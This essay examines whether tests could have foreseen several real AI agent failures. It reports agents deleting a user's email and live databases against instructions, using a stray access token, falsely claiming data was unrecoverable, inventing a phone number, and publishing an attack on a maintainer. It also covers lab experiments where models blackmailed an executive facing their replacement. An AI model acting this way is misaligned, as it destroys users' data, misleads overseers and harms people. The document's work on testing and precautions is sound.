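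This explanation rests on Yue's account. Her screenshot shows the deletions and her attempts to stop them, but only the summary could show that the instruction was missing. The agent wrote that it had broken her instruction, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes its promise that this would not happen again, but a model's description of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. Yue also left open another possible cause. When someone suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something.

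A lost instruction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, since she sent them during the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command, and none of the messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone. Anyone could have found this second fault with the toy inbox by interrupting the agent halfway through and seeing whether it stopped.

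### What people had written before February 2026

Tom's Hardware ran its report under the line "It's almost like we could all see this one coming". It called it "borderline guaranteed" that the agent would forget Yue's instruction, because Yue had given it in the main chat. One reader added that thousands of people had predicted this kind of thing. Both were writing after the event, so what people wrote beforehand is better evidence of whether the failure was predictable.

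Warnings about compaction did exist. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers published in September 2025, warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later, and advises developers to tune their summarising prompts on complex agent runs. A December 2025 blog post, *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025), came much closer to what happened to Yue. It describes a session in which Claude wrote down a coding convention while breaking it, and attributes the lapse to compaction. It also warns that instructions from early in a long session may be gone by the end. By January 2026 OpenClaw (2026) had documented a feature that can save lasting notes to disk just before a compaction, so its developers evidently expected compaction to lose things worth keeping.

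An engineer could build a test from the description "after compaction, the agent acts against an instruction the user gave early in the session". At that level of description, the grade is at least "predicted", because the December post predicted the failure and gave a mild example from ordinary use. These warnings do not mention email or approval, but a tester would not have needed those details. The evidence may well be stronger than this, because public bug trackers for coding agents hold dozens of complaints about what agents forget after compaction, and some of them may have described a lost prohibition before February 2026.

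Published experiments were harder to find than warnings. In August 2026, *Context Compaction Theory* still described compaction as almost unstudied by formal methods. Salle and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Lindenbauer and others of two ways to shorten a coding agent's history. Both methods kept the original task prompt in the agent's context throughout, so the experiment could not have shown an agent losing a rule from that prompt, and it might even have reassured a careful reader.

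People who worried about OpenClaw also had other dangers in mind. On 30 January 2026, just over three weeks before the deletion, Willison (2026) wrote in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* that OpenClaw was his current pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". His reason was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email, though he didn't claim this was the only danger. A user who heeded his warning and had time for one safety test would have planted a malicious email in the toy inbox, and would have learned nothing about compaction.

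"We could all see this one coming" is therefore a fair claim about developers who had worked with compaction, but a doubtful one about everyone who had installed a two-month-old assistant. *OpenClaw memory masterclass*, a guide for users, claims that every OpenClaw user runs into this loss of instructions. That may be true, but the guide was published after the incident and discusses it, so it is poor evidence of what users knew beforehand.

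### Whether a larger test inbox would have caught it

A tester could have found this fault without knowing about compaction. The most obvious difference between a toy inbox and a real one is size, and testers ordinarily try software on a realistic amount of data. Someone who filled the test inbox just to check the agent's speed might have seen it start deleting emails. The missing emails would also have been easy to notice. Of the four chances that multiply to give P(found), the first and last are therefore high here, which is unusual.

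Prompted by Yue's case, Wang and colleagues later built roughly this test. They assembled an inbox of 460 emails, mostly from the public archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and gave an agent tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going, but never approved a deletion.

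Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted at least one email in 30 of them. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those, and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was lost. Tom's Hardware's "borderline guaranteed" is not far off for the forgetting, at least in this set-up, but the agent still deleted nothing in most of the sessions where it had lost the instruction.

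These results also show why Yue's weeks of success were such weak evidence about how the agent would handle her real inbox. The toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so her instruction stayed in the model's context, and a hundred more successes there would have been no better evidence. Developers can be misled in the same way. *Building an internal agent* describes starting with a crude method of compaction that worked poorly, which hardly mattered at first because the agents rarely ran out of context.

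Even a rehearsal long enough to trigger one early compaction might have been misleading. In a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long sessions and checked whether the summaries kept them. On one collection of agent sessions, the summaries kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000. With the summarising prompt used in the inbox experiment, 80% of constraints survived when they came in the user's last message, but only 36% when they came in the first. Yue's real inbox was a much harder test because it was very long and her instruction came before the email.

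A larger test inbox would have cost nothing to fill, and losing its contents would have done no harm. If Yue's agent had failed as often as the one in the experiment, a single run would have had a 30% chance of exposing the fault. Five independent runs would have raised that to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Five runs take little work, but the tester has to think of repeating the test. Someone who ran it once would probably have seen the agent pass and moved on to the real inbox more confident than before.

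The 30% is best treated as a rough guide. It comes from one model, which may not be the one Yue used. The sample is also effectively smaller than 100 sessions, because the researchers made them by continuing each of 20 compacted sessions five times, with a slightly different message each time.

The agent sometimes stopped before compaction, treating the task as finished, so the scripted user had to tell it how many emails remained, and the researchers replaced any session that ended too soon. They knew the test needed a compaction, but a tester who did not know this might have accepted the early finish as a pass. The number of emails needed to trigger compaction also depends on the model. The 460 emails came to about 157,000 tokens, or roughly 340 each, so a model with a million-token window that compacts at 90% would need more than 2,600.

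Even so, the objection is largely right about the lost instruction. The danger was already documented, the condition missing from the rehearsal was ordinary, and a patient tester had a good chance of seeing the fault in an afternoon. The objection applies even more strongly to OpenClaw's developers, who knew how their compaction worked and could expect people to connect real inboxes.

Finding the fault might not have led to a reliable fix. Commenters told Yue to put her rule in OpenClaw's memory file, which survives compaction. But when Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails. Software that blocked deletions until Yue clicked a button would have protected her inbox better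 than a reminder.

### The App Store dry runs

The second rehearsal was part of the App Store experiment, which the research project CRUX published in April 2026. It also used OpenClaw, this time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Before the real attempt, Kapoor and colleagues did two dry runs to check their set-up and fixed the many problems they found in the software around the model. Preparing the machine, the accounts and the logging took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees.

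In the dry runs, the agent wrote and built an app, logged in to Apple's developer site, fetched certificates and filled in forms. It did not submit anything for review, because the team did not want to clog Apple's queue with test apps. The dry runs therefore left out the submission process, which was the part of the job the experiment was meant to study.

In the real run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted the app within 45 minutes. It then waited ten days for Apple's decision, and the software woke it every five minutes to check. People stepped in five times during the run. Kapoor and colleagues attributed four of the interventions to Apple's rules and to faults in the set-up, such as a crash of the OpenClaw software. The fifth was the agent's own fault, because it could no longer find the Apple developer credentials the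 team had given it earlier. When a team member suggested reusing them, the agent searched, found an access key still in its hidden folder, and went back to monitoring the review.

A fuller dry run might have shown that the agent would lose the credentials. The loss happened during the long wait for review, so the length of the rehearsal would have mattered more than Apple's involvement. The team could have built a mock status page that always read "in review" and left the agent checking it. A faithful copy, with up to 2,880 checks over ten days, would have nearly doubled the cost of the experiment, because almost all the money was spent on the wait. Waking the agent every half hour, OpenClaw's default, would have been much cheaper but would have given it fewer chances to fail.

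The agent lost the credentials once in one run, so nobody knows how often it would have lost them in mock runs. Kapoor and colleagues describe the fault as poor memory management over a long task and do not say whether compaction played a part. That type of fault was already well known, notably from the simulated vending machine. But finding this example of it in advance might have cost almost $1,000, while the team dealt with it during the real run by sending one message.

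The phone number is different because the agent entered it before submission. A dry run could have gone as far as the last screen of Apple's form and stopped without sending anything to a reviewer. This would have taken little extra time, since it would not have included the wait for review. The agent did fill in some forms during the dry runs, but Kapoor and colleagues do not report whether any of them asked for a phone number.

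The agent might well have invented a number in rehearsal too. The team had told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count the times it needed avoidable help. They wanted to make clear that it could ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but they suspect the instruction also encouraged it to make up a number instead of asking for one. A rehearsal with the same instruction would have put the agent under the same pressure.

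A longer dry run might well have recorded the fault without anyone noticing it. The agent made up a plausible phone number, using one of those reserved for fiction, and Apple approved the app. The team was checking on the agent every day but did not discover the made-up number until a later review of the logs. In a dry run, the team would have seen a completed form, just as it would if the rehearsal had succeeded. The team was looking for bugs in its software, and this would not have looked like one.

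### Failures in logs that nobody had read

Laboratory records already contain failures of this kind. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The team used language models to help inspect the logs and found behaviour that nobody had reported. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Others had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks.

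Suppose an airline's agent charges the wrong card for a real passenger. A critic could point to these logs and correctly say that a laboratory test had already shown the failure. But the critic could say the same even if nobody had read the logs beforehand, so nobody had been warned.

The grade "shown" therefore needs two dates, the day the agent failed in a test and the day somebody noticed. The first date is enough for the record version of the objection. The foresight version requires either that somebody noticed the test failure before the field failure or that there is good reason to think an ordinary team would have read the logs.

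The leaderboard's logs total 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per run. One person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need about sixty years to finish them, though much of the text may be repetition. Language models have made it affordable to read logs at this scale, and the leaderboard study is good evidence for the critics here because it found faults that no one had previously described. Even so, a team that doesn't know what to look for has far more work to do than a critic who searches the same logs after an incident.

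A benchmark score can also fail to reflect the fault behind Yue's deleted inbox. Salle and colleagues gave agents long tasks and varied how soon the software compacted their sessions. Scores hardly changed for the two models that had million-token windows and compacted often enough to compare. The researchers had another model read the summaries that compaction produced in one benchmark, where agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and about two were missing by the tenth compaction.

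The scores held up because an agent can reread its files to recover its progress, but the rules existed only in the conversation. The rule counts come from only two programming tasks, though real coding sessions showed a similar pattern. In those sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Yue's instruction to wait was the kind that compaction dropped more often. An evaluator who looked only at scores could have run tests in which agents repeatedly lost such instructions and still reported that compaction did no harm.

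## Coding agents that deleted live databases

Seven months before Yue lost her email, another agent destroyed data after its user had told it to change nothing. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He was trying out "vibe coding", which means building an app by telling an agent in plain language what to make. He used Replit, a platform for building and hosting software with an agent's help. The Stack reports that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

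### The Replit deletion

On 17 July 2025, the eighth day of the project, Lemkin posted that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

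The deletion happened during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", when the agent should have changed nothing without his permission. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it* reports that the freeze was also in a file of directives for the agent. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent could reach the live data because Replit gave each app only one database. Software teams normally keep a development database, where programmers can try things out on test data, separate from the production database, which serves real users. SaaStr says it never occurred to its team that the two would be the same.

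When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. Like the apology from Yue's agent, this reply is weak evidence about the cause. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check whether one of his later requests seemed to lift the freeze.

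The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, because it had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and he did so himself. Replit's quick-start guide already said that rolling an app back to an earlier checkpoint also reverses changes to its database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. The agent could have been guessing if it had no information about the rollback feature, though SaaStr describes the false statement as part of an attempt at concealment.

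On 20 July, Masad confirmed the deletion and called it "Unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit started automatically giving apps separate development and production databases, improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation, and began work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that any of them would enforce a freeze.

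### Testing agents with imitation tools

By then researchers had known for almost two years how to test an agent's destructive actions without risking real data. In September 2023, *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, described a system called ToolEmu. The tester writes a description of each tool, such as a command line or a bank account, and gives the agent a task. When the agent calls a tool, a second language model reads the description and the earlier steps and writes what the tool would plausibly have returned, so the tool itself never runs. Another model then reads the whole session and judges whether the agent did anything risky.

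The researchers wrote 144 test cases for 36 sets of tools. The safest agent, based on GPT-4, behaved riskily in 39.4% of cases with a basic prompt and in 23.9% with a prompt that set out safety requirements. Human judges thought that 68.8% of the failures identified with ToolEmu could really happen. A team using the method would have had to discard almost a third of its reported failures, which is tolerable when each test takes so little effort. The researchers also tried to reproduce seven severe failures from an imitation command line on a real one, and succeeded with six. This took eight hours, compared with less than fifteen minutes in the imitation.

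Those models are long out of date, and we can infer little from their failure rates about how often Claude Opus 4 would have deleted a database in 2025. ToolEmu matters here because it was public and inexpensive. But its imitation contains only what the tester knows to describe. If Lemkin's team at SaaStr had built one, they would have described two databases, because they believed there were two, and the agent could have wiped the development copy without alarming anybody.

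Newer tests use real tools inside a sandbox, so an evaluator can check whether a file still exists instead of asking a model whether the agent's actions sounded dangerous. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya and colleagues), published in the same month as the Replit deletion, gives agents working command lines, file systems and web browsers for more than 350 tasks. In the tasks where something unsafe could happen, Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely 51.2% of the time and o3-mini 72.7%. Later, OpenAI began using its system cards, the safety documents released with its models, to report how well each coding model avoids destroying a user's data.

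### What was on record before July 2025

The destructive command, the breach of the freeze and the false report each need their own grade.

An engineer could describe the first as "an agent with a command line destroys data that its user wanted to keep". The ToolEmu experiments had shown this in older models, so the grade is "shown". OpenAI had also published a related warning in January 2025. Its system card for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, reported that an early version made 13 mistakes in 100 ordinary tasks. Five of them were severe or hard to reverse, including removing labels from emails in bulk. OpenAI responded in part by making Operator ask the user before taking consequential actions.

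Earlier tests provide less evidence of failures like the breach of the freeze. In most of ToolEmu's test cases, the instructions leave out something important and the agent fails by filling the gap recklessly, but Lemkin's instruction was complete. The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* comes closer, because its agents have written rules about which changes they may make to a shop's or airline's database, and the scoring compares the final database with what it should contain. In 2024, agents based on the best models failed more than half of these tasks, sometimes by making a change that the rules forbade. These failures are still quite different from "an agent alters a database after its user has told it to change nothing at all", so on this evidence the grade is "kind known".

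Whether the false report was a known kind of failure again depends on the wording. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and defended the claims when challenged. Lemkin had complained of fake reports the day before the deletion. So "an agent misreports its own work" was already on record, even for this agent in this project, and researchers saw it again in OpenClaw agents in 2026. For the narrower wording, "an agent tells its user that recoverable data is gone for good", these sources support only "kind known". The false report could have done the most lasting harm of the three, since a user who believed it might never have tried the rollback.

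### Who could have run the test

After the incident, experienced developers told TechTarget that they weren't surprised. In CPO Magazine, Richard Bird, chief security officer at Singulr AI, condemned Replit for separating the databases only after 30 million users had signed up. Both judgements came after the event, but Bird's doesn't depend on a feeling that the deletion was obvious. Keeping development away from live data was standard practice long before coding agents existed, because human programmers also run the wrong command.

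Replit's own blog provides better evidence. Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, dates the Replit post *The Safest Place for Vibe Coding* to 15 May 2025, two months before the deletion. According to Plushcap's summary, Replit was sandboxing its agent to stop it accidentally erasing key files, and was introducing separate development and production databases. The company had therefore recognised that its agent might erase things by accident and had chosen the right protection for databases, but Lemkin's app did not have that protection in July.

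Replit could have tested for the deletion in an afternoon. An engineer would create an app, fill its database with made-up customers, declare a freeze, make a query return nothing, and keep talking to the agent. Counting the records before and after would show whether any had been deleted. Three of the four probabilities that multiply to give P(found) were high for Replit. Its staff had already thought of accidental erasure, they had good reason to choose this test because the product was sold on its safety, and an empty database would be hard to miss.

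The agent's failure rate is uncertain. Lemkin worked with the agent for more than 100 hours before he lost the database, and nobody has published how often other users' agents deleted theirs. If the agent wiped the data in one session out of a hundred, Replit would have needed about 300 test sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen, and most teams would have stopped long before that.

An even quicker test would not have required the agent to misbehave. The engineer could have asked the agent to delete one invented customer from a live app and watched whether it succeeded. This takes a few minutes and gives nearly the same result every time, because it tests what the agent is able to do. It would have shown that no safeguard stopped the agent from deleting live data, so users had only the agent's obedience to protect them. That is reason enough to block the action, even though the test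 would not have predicted that the agent would ignore a freeze.

Replit was better placed than anyone else to run these tests. Anthropic could have tested whether its models respect a freeze, but it did not design Replit's databases, and the same mistake would have destroyed only test data in an app with separate test and live databases. An outside researcher could have opened an account and run either test, but had less reason to choose Replit over its many competitors. Lemkin could have practised on a throwaway app. By the eighth day he had ample warning that the agent was unreliable, but he thought his live data was somewhere else.

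The foresight version of the objection is therefore about as strong here as it ever gets, if critics direct it at Replit. But it is doubtful that a test would have changed anything. Replit was already introducing the right fix, so a test would mostly have given it a reason to do so sooner.

### The same failure in 2026

After the Replit deletion was in the news, no company selling or connecting coding agents could reasonably call a similar deletion unforeseeable. When one happens, it is more useful to ask why nobody tested for it or blocked it, and the answer differs from case to case.

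In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. The agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, on Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the deletion took nine seconds and a single command to Railway, which hosted the data. The same command wiped the backups stored with the database. The agent had been working on a test version of the software and had assumed that the deletion would affect only that version.

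The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's machine. In Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted data through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command directly deleted the data immediately and permanently. Railway had built other protections too, but the agent bypassed them by using the older, direct route. Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that direct deletions now have the same 48-hour delay and named the incident as the reason.

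A Railway engineer could have run a simple test without any AI, by sending the delete command to a dummy database and trying to undo it. The company clearly knew that customers delete things by mistake, or it would not have built the delay into its website. Its reason for not adding one to the direct route was reasonable when the programs using that route were scripts that people had written and checked in advance. It became much less reasonable once agents were composing commands as they went, and by April 2026 Railway had had nine months since the Replit deletion to reconsider.

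The record was more specific about the agent's use of the token. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the same model, was published in February 2026, two months before the incident. It reported that the model sometimes took risky steps without asking. In one case the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site for storing code, and used a misplaced token that it knew belonged to somebody else. At the level of "an agent uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task", the grade is "shown". However, Anthropic saw the GitHub case while its own staff were using the model. The case is therefore a success for trying the model on real work and reading what it did, and only weak support for the claim that a laboratory test would have been enough.

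Crane also reports that Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this", so the company apparently had evaluations for something of the kind. What they covered is unclear. If they only tested the tools that Railway had built for agents, they would have missed an agent that went around those tools, and passing them would have given the company false confidence, much as the toy inbox did for Yue.

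A test modelled closely on the Replit deletion could also have missed the PocketOS one. It would have checked whether an agent obeys a freeze, or whether it can change live data with the permissions its platform gives it, but the PocketOS agent got its permission from a file it came across. The description "a coding agent deletes a live database" covers both cases but gives an engineer little idea of what test to build, so even a well-publicised failure gives less guidance about the next one than people might expect from the headlines.

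In another case, more testing would have revealed little new. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to update a website when the agent destroyed the site's live system, including years of course data. A set-up mistake on a new laptop had left the software unable to distinguish what was real from duplicates it could safely remove. Claude Code has settings that make it ask before acting. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's support staff. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed the safety checks by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. More testing by Anthropic would have helped him only if the company had then made some of those checks compulsory.

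Better models have not ended these failures. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. We can't use these reports to estimate how often agents delete databases, because journalists don't cover the sessions in which the data survived.

According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can read the production database but cannot change it. Publishing a new version of an app may bypass this block, because Replit then applies changes in the structure of the development database to the production one. In an undated thread on Replit's forum, *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, one user complains that the agent twice deleted a customer's database, and another describes it replacing a whole table when asked to build something new. The posts don't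 establish how the data was lost. Replit could test whether publishing bypasses the block by having the agent replace a table in a dummy app, publishing the app, and counting the rows that are left.

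## The agent that attacked a software maintainer, and the blackmail experiments before it

About two weeks before Yue lost her email, another OpenClaw agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Eight months before that attack, Anthropic had published experiments in which AI agents blackmailed a man who stood in their way. People have described the attack in very different ways, and whether the experiments had already shown the same failure depends on the description.

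### The declined code

The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. On 10 February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small change to make the library faster. The agent reported on its blog, in *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), that its first attempt replaced one function in all 52 places where it occurred, and that the project's automatic checks failed almost immediately. The agent then limited the change to three places where it judged the replacement safe, and measured a 36% saving in time.

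*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) explains that matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, so closing the agent's request was routine. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners to practise on, and writing it up had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

The agent searched the maintainer's record on GitHub and found that the project had accepted a similar improvement of his that saved only 25%. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it under the closed request. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent listed its lessons from the dispute, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It later apologised, but it left the attack online and kept offering code to other projects.

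In a follow-up post, Shambaugh wrote that about a quarter of the comments he had seen online took the agent's side. He also wrote that the maintainers had since decided the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

### What the operator revealed

At first nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh obtained a log of its GitHub activity, which showed it working day and night for 59 hours and publishing the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand, but someone could still have sent it instructions at any point. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but added that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

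The operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, though one line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not". After the complaints began, the operator told the agent to be more professional. The operator left it running for six days after the attack.

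The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, the plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech, not stand down when it was right, and not be an asshole. It contained no instruction to hurt anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have written them.

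Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. These are one man's estimates, and he was the target, but he sets out the evidence for each possibility and his estimates seem reasonable.

We know even less about the model. The operator switched between several models from different companies, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the model as unknown. Slashdot reports that the operator deleted the machines the agent ran on. Even the reproduction version of the objection is hard to check, because anyone who staged a similar refusal would have to test a different agent.

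### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* in June 2025. The title is Anthropic's term for a model independently and intentionally choosing a harmful action, as a disloyal employee might. In the main experiment, a model played Alex, an agent instructed to serve American interests. Alex monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. The emails it read showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace it with a system that had the opposite goals, and that he was having an affair.

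The researchers deliberately removed the peaceful options. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that anyone who might succeed Kyle agreed with him. Nobody told the models to blackmail him, but blackmail appeared to be the only option that would work.

Anthropic tested 16 models, with 100 runs each. It also ran a version in which the replacement shared the model's goals, so the model faced the threat of replacement but its goals did not conflict with the company's. The table gives the blackmail rates for some of the models.

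| Model | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone in the control condition, which had neither a threat nor a goal conflict, so information about the affair was not enough to cause blackmail. A separate experiment showed that harmful behavior did not require a threat of replacement. Anthropic assured the models that they would not be replaced, gave them a goal that clashed with the company's new direction, and had a supposed rival ask for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4% to 100%.

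In a few runs, models did things that the blackmail figures don't measure. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash emailed the whole company about Kyle's affair, reasoning that this could wreck his reputation and perhaps get him fired before he could shut the model down. This is the closest case Anthropic reported to what happened to Shambaugh.

Anthropic acknowledged that the setting was artificial. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They forced a choice between failure and harm, where a real workplace would offer other options. They also placed the important facts close together, which may have led the models to use all of them. Anthropic did not expect such scenarios to be common for the models of the time, and wrote that nothing in the research suggested those models tended to blackmail people spontaneously.

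### What Anthropic had called unlikely

In his first post, which the AI Incident Database reprints, Shambaugh wrote that Anthropic "called these scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely". Anthropic's wording was milder, and its main text does not contain the phrase "extremely unlikely". It wrote that it "seems unlikely" that any of the exact scenarios would occur in the real world, but it considered them all possible and expected the risk of similar ones to grow as companies deployed more agents. It used "extremely contrived" only for another experiment, in which a model could leave a trapped executive to die by cancelling an emergency alert.

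The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* then put Shambaugh's paraphrase in quotation marks and attributed it to Anthropic. The paraphrase has some basis, since Anthropic called the current probability of such harm very low. But it omits that Anthropic also advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little human oversight, and released its code so that others could build more realistic tests. Anyone who read only the paraphrase would think the company had discovered a danger and then dismissed it.

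### Four wordings of one failure

The main evidence from before the attack on Shambaugh comes from Anthropic's experiments and one episode outside the lab. Willison recalled that in December 2025, agents from a project called AI Village had pestered well-known open-source developers with unwanted "acts of kindness". The episode showed that agents would bother such people uninvited, but it was not hostile. The table grades this evidence at four levels of description.

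| Wording of the failure | Closest match before February 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| An agent harms someone who blocks its goal | The blackmail experiments | Shown |
| An agent uses what it has found out about a person to threaten or damage their reputation and so get its way | The blackmail experiments, including the email to all staff | Shown |
| An agent publicly attacks someone over an ordinary refusal | Attacks under much greater pressure | Kind known |
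| A coding agent publishes a researched attack on a named reviewer who declined its code | None found | Unrecorded |

The bottom row is "unrecorded" because nobody seems to have predicted even the broader failure in the row above, a public attack in response to an ordinary refusal.

Every row describes the same facts, but the verdict ranges from "shown" to "unrecorded" depending on the wording. The top wording favours the critic, because it would also cover almost any future case in which an agent harms someone who is in its way. The bottom wording favours the developer, because most failures are new when described in that much detail. The rule so far has been to describe a failure specifically enough that an engineer could build a test from the description. That rule doesn't settle this case, because an engineer could build a test from either of the middle wordings, and the two tests would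 be quite different.

A neutral rule is to choose wording for which the same test or fix would apply to both the earlier finding and the later failure. Someone applying the rule starts with the narrow wording and removes every detail that doesn't affect the test or the fix, ideally without knowing what the earlier record contains.

A test doesn't need the details of the matplotlib case. A refusal from any other software project would do just as well, and perhaps one from a magazine editor would too. But the refusal has to be ordinary, and the agent needs other options and somewhere to publish. Anthropic's simulation had a threat of replacement or a direct conflict of goals, and few ways out. An agent could behave well there, or behave badly only there, and we would learn little about how it would respond to a routine rejection. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers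 changed the reason for replacing the model, and the matplotlib case differs from either version by far more than that. The third wording is therefore the right one for a test, and the grade is "kind known".

A broader fix is software that holds every message about a named person until a human approves it. This would have stopped the blackmail, the email to all staff and the attack on Shambaugh. The second wording is right for this fix, and the grade is "shown".

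A critic who claims that a test would have caught the failure has to describe the failure in the terms the test used, and the record gives that claim only modest support. There is a much better case that people had enough warning to take precautions, because the failure can then be described in terms of what those precautions cover. Anthropic had recommended human approval for any action with irreversible consequences, and the agent itself called its attack a permanent public record. The operator had instead told the agent not to ask.

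Other fixes would have been less certain to work. Anthropic had tried telling the models not to use personal affairs as leverage, and Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 37% of runs, so the line in SOUL.md about not being an asshole was unlikely to be enough. Daily AI Bites (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it trained the blackmail out of newer Claude models. That training could have protected Shambaugh only if the agent was running on one of those models when it wrote the post and if training against blackmail also discourages angry blog posts, neither of which is known.

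Maintainers were already rejecting a lot of AI-written code, so rejection was an obvious situation for an ordinary team to test. But the team would mostly have wanted to see whether the agent corrected its work, and might not have given it a blog or a combative personality. The failure may also be rare. Shambaugh notes that the agent kept submitting code but made no other attacks. A team might therefore have needed many runs to see one, as with the Replit deletion.

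### When a warning looks unrealistic

People can also make the opposite mistake to hindsight bias, by discounting a laboratory result as unrealistic until something like it happens. This happened to some extent with the blackmail result. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, called it one of the "most entertaining details" in the document where Anthropic first reported it, though that is not quite a dismissal. Fortune (2025) defended Anthropic's openness that May but expressed concern about "fear-mongering headlines" over tests that used fictional scenarios.

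People had good reasons to discount the blackmail results at the time. The researchers had revised the prompts to encourage blackmail and closed off the alternatives, so the results could not be used to estimate how often it would happen in an office. The control runs were reassuring, and Anthropic knew of no real case. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting, it concluded in 64.8% of 500 runs that it was, so the scenario cannot have been very convincing.

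Sceptics also questioned the researchers' motives. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), published three days after Shambaugh's first post, argued that safety researchers need to find danger much as social science doctoral students need to find a significant correlation. The incentive is real, but anyone could repeat this experiment, and the incentive is a better reason to repeat it than to ignore it.

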